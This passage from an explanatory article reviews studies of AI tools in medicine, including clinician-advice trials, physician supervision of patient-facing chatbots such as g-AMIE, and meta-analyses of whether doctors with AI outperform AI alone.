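Treatment failure was rare, so the trial could detect only a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect whether AI would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. With about 4,650 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, we would expect 93 failures without AI. If AI prevented 15% of them, 79 would remain, a difference of 14. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(93 + 79) ≈ 13, so a real 15% reduction would be hard to tell from luck. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

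A 15% fall in errors would probably prevent fewer than 15% of failures, because many common illnesses get better despite the wrong treatment and some get worse despite the right one. An unnecessary antibiotic is a treatment error, for example, but patients rarely return within two weeks because of it. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

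Clinicians also acted on only part of the advice. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and remembered what they learned. That would make the two groups more alike.

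A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, which would raise a note's ratings even if the patient's treatment didn't change. There was little improvement in the specific decisions the trial measured. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it, counting no antibiotics as correct when none were needed. There was no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, but these decisions were far more common than treatment failure, so rarity alone can't explain the lack of improvement. The most encouraging finding about prescribing was that antibiotic spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

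The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, announced that the tool "improved clinician decisions". That fairly describes the panel's ratings, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often.

### When physicians saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), describes a study that distinguished better notes from better care. It included 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided all the treatment.

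The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia for patients with relevant symptoms, to compare the plans with the results.

The health workers welcomed the feedback. They said it helped them to give better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians and laboratory tests showed much less improvement:

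| | Before LLM feedback | After LLM feedback | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error, according to the physician | 64.2% | 63.3% | No |
| Plans with a missing drug, according to the physician | 38.3% | 35.8% | Yes |
| Tests of little use, per 100 patients, according to the physician | 8.0 | 10.2 | Yes |
| Unneeded or negative malaria tests | 52.2% | 48.3% | Yes |
| Unneeded or negative urine infection tests | 7.1% | 10.7% | Yes |
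| Unneeded or negative anaemia tests | 8.2% | 13.4% | Yes |
| Wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% | No |

The physicians' ratings come from a sample of 491 patients, because a software error had spoiled the blinding for earlier ones. The LLM led health workers to order fewer pointless malaria tests, but 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection. One extra test of each kind was positive. The extra tests did not noticeably reduce the number of missed cases, though negative tests can still be worth doing when they cost 50 cents.

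Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians who had never met the patients to review the written plans for 59 of them. The share of plans in which these reviewers found errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the LLM's feedback. The share in which the physicians who had examined the same patients found errors fell by only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This difference matters for Penda's studies because the physicians who rated the notes had not examined the patients either.

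The physicians on site may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the LLM often prompted health workers to treat. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given proper weight to strokes that treatment could prevent years later. The physicians on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients were also unusual, because they were chosen either for a first plan that looked especially harmful or for a large change in the physician's rating.

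The study also tested how well clinicians chose which advice to follow. The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The health workers were told to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away, so their judgement did little to separate good advice from bad. They could reject any recommendation but often lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad one. More experienced clinicians might choose better, and these health workers were seeing many patients whom they would normally have referred to a physician.

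Like AI Consult, the LLM depended on what the health worker had written down. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers replaced her description of the patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's and ran the LLM again. Its advice about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

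## How can a doctor supervise an AI that talks to patients?

AI Consult advises only the clinician. When an AI talks directly to patients, a doctor's ability to protect them from its mistakes depends largely on when the doctor acts. The doctor may follow the conversation live, check each reply shortly after the AI sends it, take over when the software flags a need for help, or approve all advice before the patient receives any.

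### Watching, rating and taking over

With live supervision, a physician follows the whole conversation and can stop it at any time. Google supervised AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, this way in a Boston clinic. Each chat occupies a physician from start to finish, so live supervision suits a first test on patients much better than routine care.

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service in which doctors answer members' medical questions. In 2024 it added an LLM system called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how the doctors supervise it. A patient can start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Mo's replies go out immediately, and a general practitioner must rate each one within 15 minutes. The lowest rating hides the reply from the patient, and the doctor must take over. The doctor can also stop Mo at any time, and Mo never resumes after that.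 When the chat ends, the doctor must read all of it and contact the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

During three weeks in autumn 2024, 298 patients completed a chat with Mo. Doctors rated 45 of its 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged no conversation dangerous overall. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 1%. The supervising doctors did the rating, and Alan paid for the study. Mo did not handle questions that showed signs of mental distress.

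A patient could finish a conversation with Mo before the doctor had rated its first reply, if the doctor used the full 15 minutes. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so an exchange of four messages each takes about five minutes. The compulsory contact afterwards matters because hiding a message doesn't help a patient who has already read it and taken a tablet.

Hippocratic AI, an American company, relies on escalation. Its agents phone patients about fairly low-risk matters, such as whether they are taking their drugs or how they are recovering after a hospital stay. *Polaris* (2024) describes the original design, in which one LLM conducts the conversation while specialist LLMs supply information, for example about laboratory results. By the time of *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the system had more than thirty supervisor models. Some check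 for overdoses or unsuitable over-the-counter drugs, and others assess whether a case is risky enough to escalate. The software can then transfer the call, and Brodeur and colleagues note that the company designed its agents to hand over to nurses.

When software passes only some calls to nurses, they spend time only on those calls, but they can't correct mistakes in the calls it keeps. If 100 of 10,000 calls need a nurse and the software recognises 95 of them, no professional hears the other five. Extra supervisor models reduce this number only if they miss different calls. Two models that each miss 10% of the dangerous calls will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but close to 10% if they mostly miss the same ones.

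The AI's confidence may be a poor guide to when a doctor should step in. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, but Brodeur and colleagues found no link between its confidence and the accuracy of its diagnosis. Calling a doctor only when AMIE's confidence was low would therefore have been little use for finding its wrong diagnoses.

The remaining option is to let the AI ask questions but give no advice until a physician approves it. Google calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician reviews the AI's completed work later. Its test system is g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE".

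| When a clinician acts | Example | Can a patient read wrong advice first? | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the chat | AMIE in Boston | Yes, but a physician can correct it at once | One physician throughout every chat |
| Within 15 minutes of each reply | Mo | Yes | A doctor on duty to rate every reply |
| When the software escalates | Hippocratic AI | Yes, and perhaps no clinician will notice | Nurses, for transferred calls only |
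| Before any advice goes out | g-AMIE | Only if the AI breaks its rule, or the physician approves bad advice | A physician for every case, but at any time |

### Inside g-AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individual medical advice, which g-AMIE must not give, as either a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a drug, test, referral or change of diet. The system divides its work among three agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

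The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases. In the intake phase, it asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medication and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information it has gathered and decides whether to keep asking. Once it has enough information for a provisional differential diagnosis, it enters the validation phase, where it asks questions to distinguish between the possible diagnoses and revises its hidden list of them after every answer. In the concluding phase, it reads its summary back to the patient, asks for corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

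A worried patient will often ask what is wrong with her, and a model trained to be helpful may tell her. g-AMIE therefore uses a separate guardrail agent to screen every reply before it is sent. If the agent finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts to limit the patient's wait. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible diagnoses. A real patient might find it hard to wait several hours for an answer. A clinic would also need a separate route for emergencies, because someone with crushing chest pain can't wait for a physician to open her file.

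After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard type of medical record with four sections: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and examination findings), Assessment (the likely diagnoses) and Plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). The agent writes the sections in that order, so the diagnoses build on a finished summary of the facts. It then drafts a message to the patient that explains the diagnosis and the next steps.

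All of this appears on one screen, the "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with the help of ten physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit any part of the note and the draft. She then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation. The message is at A2 on the clinical gradient, complete but held until she releases it.

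The transcript lets the physician check g-AMIE's note against what the patient said. In one case, the note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly for that reason, rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who reads the transcript can catch such an omission. It is harder to catch a problem when g-AMIE never asked the right question, because the answer isn't in the transcript.

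K Health, an American virtual clinic, already uses a related arrangement with real patients. Its chatbot takes the first history and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but a licensed clinician reviews the transcript and then deals with the patient directly.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor repeated the same scenario by text chat with g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (US clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The 20 physicians who interviewed the actors had about five years' experience or less. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians doing the interviews could not give individual advice, and they had to write their own notes and messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case in the cockpit without being told who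 had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

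g-AMIE kept to the rule about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, since the gap between 90.0% and 91.7% is a single scenario. The raters thought that none of its lapses was definitely medical advice. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. By contrast, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order blood tests because her dose needed adjusting. The boundary is blurred, however. When three raters judged 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time about which ones contained individual advice.

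g-AMIE had a large diagnostic lead, with 49 correct first diagnoses out of 60 against 38 and 32 for the two groups of clinicians, although an AI model marked the answers. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the result to rank clinicians. They designed the workflow around an AI, gave the clinicians no special training in it, and think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Physicians learn to form and test a diagnosis while they take a history, so being told not to share it may have disrupted their thinking. The same caution applies to the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' lead over the physicians. The study included the clinician groups to put g-AMIE's results in context and did not reproduce how they work in practice.

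Physicians probably lose some of their advantage over AI when they can only type. In the text study, g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the red flags (signs of serious illness) on the examiners' list, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40.0% and 51.7%. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a later Google experiment with 120 simulated video calls, some with primary care physicians and others with an AI. Google's system, in which a "Planner" agent monitors a "Talker" agent, matched or beat the physicians on 68 of 140 aspects of the consultation, but the physicians did better overall, particularly at spotting red flags and guiding physical examinations. The two studies used different systems and scenarios, so the comparison is loose.

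Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. At that rate, a physician could review about five cases in the time three consultations take. But the consultation time comes from an earlier study, and the saving would be smaller if spoken appointments are quicker than typed ones. g-AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review, and the physicians described reviewing as demanding.

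### When the physicians edited the drafts

The bottom row of the table suggests that a doctor's review does not necessarily improve an AI's work. In 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3%), the physician's edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses. They made no difference in 43 scenarios and lowered the quality in 13 (21.7% of all 60). They improved it in the other four. If help and harm were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time.

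A ceiling effect may explain part of this. A list that already ranks the right diagnosis first can only stay the same or get worse, and g-AMIE produced more such lists than the clinicians did. Vedadi and colleagues mention a similar idea, regression towards the mean, in which changes to unusually good work tend to bring it closer to average. Distrust of AI is a less likely explanation because the reviewers did not know which drafts came from g-AMIE, though they may have guessed from the length of its notes.

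Many edits also had other aims and would do little to raise a rating of diagnostic quality. Physicians shortened the notes, often by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses, and some edited with billing records in mind. They added urgent referrals and warnings about when to seek help. They also consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians' notes. Edits improved the plans for follow-up but tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse.

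Independent raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought the physician had too little information to send one. Some physicians complained that they could not contact the patient with a question, which many would do in practice. Better training and a more flexible interface might help.

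I think these results weaken the case for physician review as a way to improve diagnoses, but not as a safeguard. Sixty scenarios are too few to show how often a physician would stop a rare, dangerous mistake, and preventing one could be worth a small loss of average quality. A clinic would need to measure both how often review prevents such mistakes and how much it lowers average quality. It could also ask physicians to change the list of diagnoses only when they can name a specific error in it. Other trials have found that doctors can lower the accuracy of an AI they are checking, and the next section examines why.

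### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested a different version of AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Adults with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, presenting them as topics to discuss with their doctor. No physician had approved these diagnoses, so one of seven specially trained physicians watched each conversation through a shared screen.

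These supervisors had to stop the chat if they saw a risk that someone would come to harm, severe distress caused by the chat or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They made no such stops in 100 completed conversations, but they did speak up three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Supervisors also talked to every patient after the chat, with instructions to correct any errors.

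Eight weeks after 98 patients went to their appointments, physicians read their records to establish each final diagnosis. That diagnosis was among the first seven entries on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. A doctor can use a list of seven to check for a diagnosis she might have missed, but a patient who reads it still doesn't know which condition she has.

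Laboratory tests, scans or other investigations confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 cases. In the other 52, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement. Because the clinic had sent AMIE's list to the treating clinicians before the visit, some may have adopted its suggestions, which would make AMIE look more accurate. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to look at the material before the visit.

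Physicians who did not know the source also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. With less information, AMIE may have been right to consider more possibilities, but investigating all of them costs more.

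Most clinicians who read the transcript found it helpful, and several said it let them spend the visit checking facts instead of collecting them. The supervisors worried that a doctor might settle on AMIE's suggestions too early.

### What a study without a control group cannot show

All the patients in the Boston study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or healthier patients. Each chat also took a supervisor's time on top of the normal appointment, so this version of the workflow could hardly have saved physicians any work.

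The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and none of the participants needed it. The study therefore did not test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency, which ChatGPT Health often failed to do in tests. It also excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. The participants spoke English, had a single main complaint and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

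They also knew that a physician was watching. A patient alone with the chatbot might press it for a firm answer or argue with it using something she had read online. Both can change what an LLM tells her, and neither was likely with a doctor on the call.

A randomised trial could answer some of these questions. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced one with Included Health, an American virtual care provider, subject to approval by an ethics board. It would compare Google's AI with standard practice for patients recruited across the United States. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

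Researchers would have to randomise the supervision itself to learn which form works best, because a comparison with standard practice would not show this. They could give every patient the same AI, have a physician approve all the advice in one group and only the escalated cases in another, and then measure harm to patients and physicians' hours. The groups would need to be large because serious harm is rare. Google Research's *SymptomAI* shows that recruitment on that scale is possible, with 13,917 people in a randomised study of AI symptom interviews, though it did not test supervision by physicians.

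## Do doctors with AI do better than doctors alone, or than AI alone?

In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits lowered the quality of the AI's diagnoses more often than they raised it. Yet doctors who use AI often do better than doctors who don't. Both can be true because the first finding compares doctors using AI with the AI alone, while the second compares them with doctors alone. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI also does better than the AI alone.

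Suppose doctors alone diagnose 70% of cases correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 85%, and doctors who use the AI diagnose 80%. The AI has augmented the doctors, but there is no complementarity, because the AI does better without them. If a clinic needs a doctor to make the decision anyway, augmentation is enough reason to buy the software. A clinic that wants to know whether the doctor improves the AI's decisions needs a study that also tested the AI alone, which many studies don't do.

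### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and people with AI. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Because the results were on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues combined them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

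| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better to start with.

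Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that tested several tasks using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

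The result also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, those with AI did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (+0.19), but only 34 results concerned such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the overall result.

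These averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic because the results varied enormously between experiments. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments decided in advance which parts of the job would go to the AI and which to the person. The meta-analysis therefore provides much evidence about people who take advice from an AI, but very little about arrangements such as deferral.

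### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and blames the poor results partly on the design of the experiments. In a typical experiment, participants had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and nobody told them which answers were right, so they could hardly learn when the AI was reliable.

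Ten of the papers included experiments that did give participants the right answers as feedback. With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), while without it they did worse (−0.17). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps people who see both the explanations and the right answers learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany a wrong answer.

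The +0.30 figure comes from only 24 results, and no experiment tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others. The experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for new experiments that vary participants' opportunity to learn.

Even if they are right, doctors get much less feedback than participants in a laboratory. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, if ever. A family doctor can't tell whether a patient who doesn't return has recovered or gone elsewhere. A hospital could make up for this by letting doctors practise with the AI on past cases and showing them the true diagnosis after each one.

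### Reviews of clinical studies

The pattern is similar in medicine. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely do better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgement. This could be because they followed the AI more often, which raises the average score whenever the AI is more accurate than they are.

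Research on LLMs in particular is still thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without an LLM, and found only ten that met its criteria. Two measured accuracy. Their pooled results suggest that clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too imprecise to show whether the LLM helped. Another two measured overall scores for diagnosis and treatment, which rose by 4.9 percentage points with an LLM. Three measured time and found no overall saving. LLMs improved the quality of documentation, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with the LLM did not consistently do better than the LLM by itself.

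The evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest for narrow tasks in which software points out something a doctor might overlook. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial with 685 patients in which AI marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Nobody could test the AI alone in this trial because a doctor has to steer the camera.

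### Three trials with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to weigh many facts instead of spotting one thing. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the others had only their normal resources. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

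Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was probably higher than most of the physicians' scores.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for the AI-alone answers, while the physicians wrote their own questions and had no training in using the chatbot. Fourteen of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once. The trial also did not test supervision, because the researchers did not ask the physicians to check a finished answer from GPT-4. The physicians could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case.

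The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, was more encouraging. It gave 92 physicians five cases with questions about treatment and testing that often had no single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

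In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help with diagnosis. They used the six cases from the first trial and wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4. It analysed each case itself, then wrote a summary of where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with criticisms of each suggested diagnosis. A member of the research team demonstrated the system at the start of each session.

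The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to two groups. Physicians in one group saw the AI's analysis before answering. Those in the other wrote their own answer to each case first, then pasted the case and their answer into the AI system and could revise the answer. Their first answers also served as the measure of how physicians performed without AI.

| | First diagnosis trial | Trial of the order of work |
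|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

The figures are medians for the first trial and averages for the second, where GPT-4's median was 89.5%. Physicians using the redesigned system scored slightly below the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall results were similar whether physicians saw the AI's analysis first or second, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

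The improvement over the first trial may have causes besides the new system. Only six of the 70 physicians had never used generative AI, and the score without AI did not come from a separate, randomly assigned group. AI also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's view, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they read it.

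A second opinion from an LLM may also be less independent than it looks. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when she answered first, against 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard her answer. If she was wrong, the AI was then less likely to suggest a diagnosis she had missed. A clinic could avoid this by sending the AI the facts of the case without the physician's opinion.

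Training physicians to use AI may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A short calculation shows how a competent doctor can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a doctor reviews every answer. She corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers but also overturns a share *w* of the right ones by mistake. The AI's remaining errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and her new errors make up (1 − *e*)*w*, so the final error rate is

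*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose she corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns only 2% of its right answers.

| AI's error rate | AI's errors that remain | Doctor's new errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Review helps when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and harms when it is wrong in 2%. The doctor is equally careful in both situations, but the better AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In 10,000 cases at an error rate of 5%, she makes 300 good corrections and 190 bad ones. At 2%, she makes 120 good corrections and 196 bad ones. The two balance when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*w*, which gives a break-even error rate of

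*e* = *w* / (*c* + *w*) = 0.02 / 0.62 ≈ 3.2%

With this doctor, the final error rate can never fall below 2%, even if the AI becomes perfect.

The formula also applies to the experiment with hotel reviews and birds. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. The final error rate on birds was 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On hotel reviews, the final error rate rose to 31%, so people must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. If they corrected 30% of its errors, they must have overturned about 17% of its right answers.

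A doctor can change both *c* and *w*. If she overrules the AI only when she is very sure, she might correct just 40% of its errors but overturn only 0.5% of its right answers. At an AI error rate of 2%, the final rate would be about 1.7%, so her review would help again. As the AI becomes more accurate, doctors therefore need to overrule it more selectively, but they still need to check its answers.

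Hospitals could estimate from their own records how often doctors are right to change an AI's answer. They would need to keep the AI's original answer, the doctor's change and the eventual diagnosis. If doctors change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, their review is adding errors overall.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) predict that AI alone will provide better care than doctors with AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, was published in *JAMA* in August 2026 and opposes the view that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They argue that LLMs already equal or outperform physicians at five tasks: asking patients for relevant information, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic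 disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, a person who tries to correct its errors will probably make the result worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several studies besides the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, and at lower cost, though the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those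 whose physicians adjusted it.

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why doctors might supervise AI badly. People, especially experts, often reject advice from an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. There is a precedent in chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for years afterwards a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers.

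The essay has limits that its authors partly acknowledge. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies found that physicians still matched or beat AI. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But its most striking comparison of AI with physicians who use it comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues that relied on GPT-4, itself a model from 2023. Two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

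A larger weakness in the argument is that many studies show AI outperforming physicians who work without it, but far fewer show it outperforming physicians who use it. In the two diagnosis trials with GPT-4, AI alone beat physicians using it by 16 points in the first but by only a few points in the second, which redesigned how physicians and AI worked together. The prediction may still prove right for some tasks. Prasad, a physician who commented on the essay, found it entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than a doctor with AI.

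### Which errors, and which patients?

The American Medical Association rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians must stay in the loop, and he doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many patients would share his reluctance, but it isn't evidence of which arrangement makes fewer mistakes.

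A better reply is that the formula above counts all errors equally. At an AI error rate of 2%, the doctor in the example corrects 120 errors and adds 196 in 10,000 cases. If the errors she corrects are on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones she adds (196/120), her review reduces total harm despite adding errors overall. Stopping a fatal drug dose may well be worth several unnecessary blood tests. Her review could also increase total harm, for example if she mostly corrects trivial errors and sometimes cancels an urgent scan. Everett and colleagues therefore say that hospitals need to estimate both how often AI makes clinicians' decisions worse and how serious the consequences are, though none of their own scores measured harm to patients.

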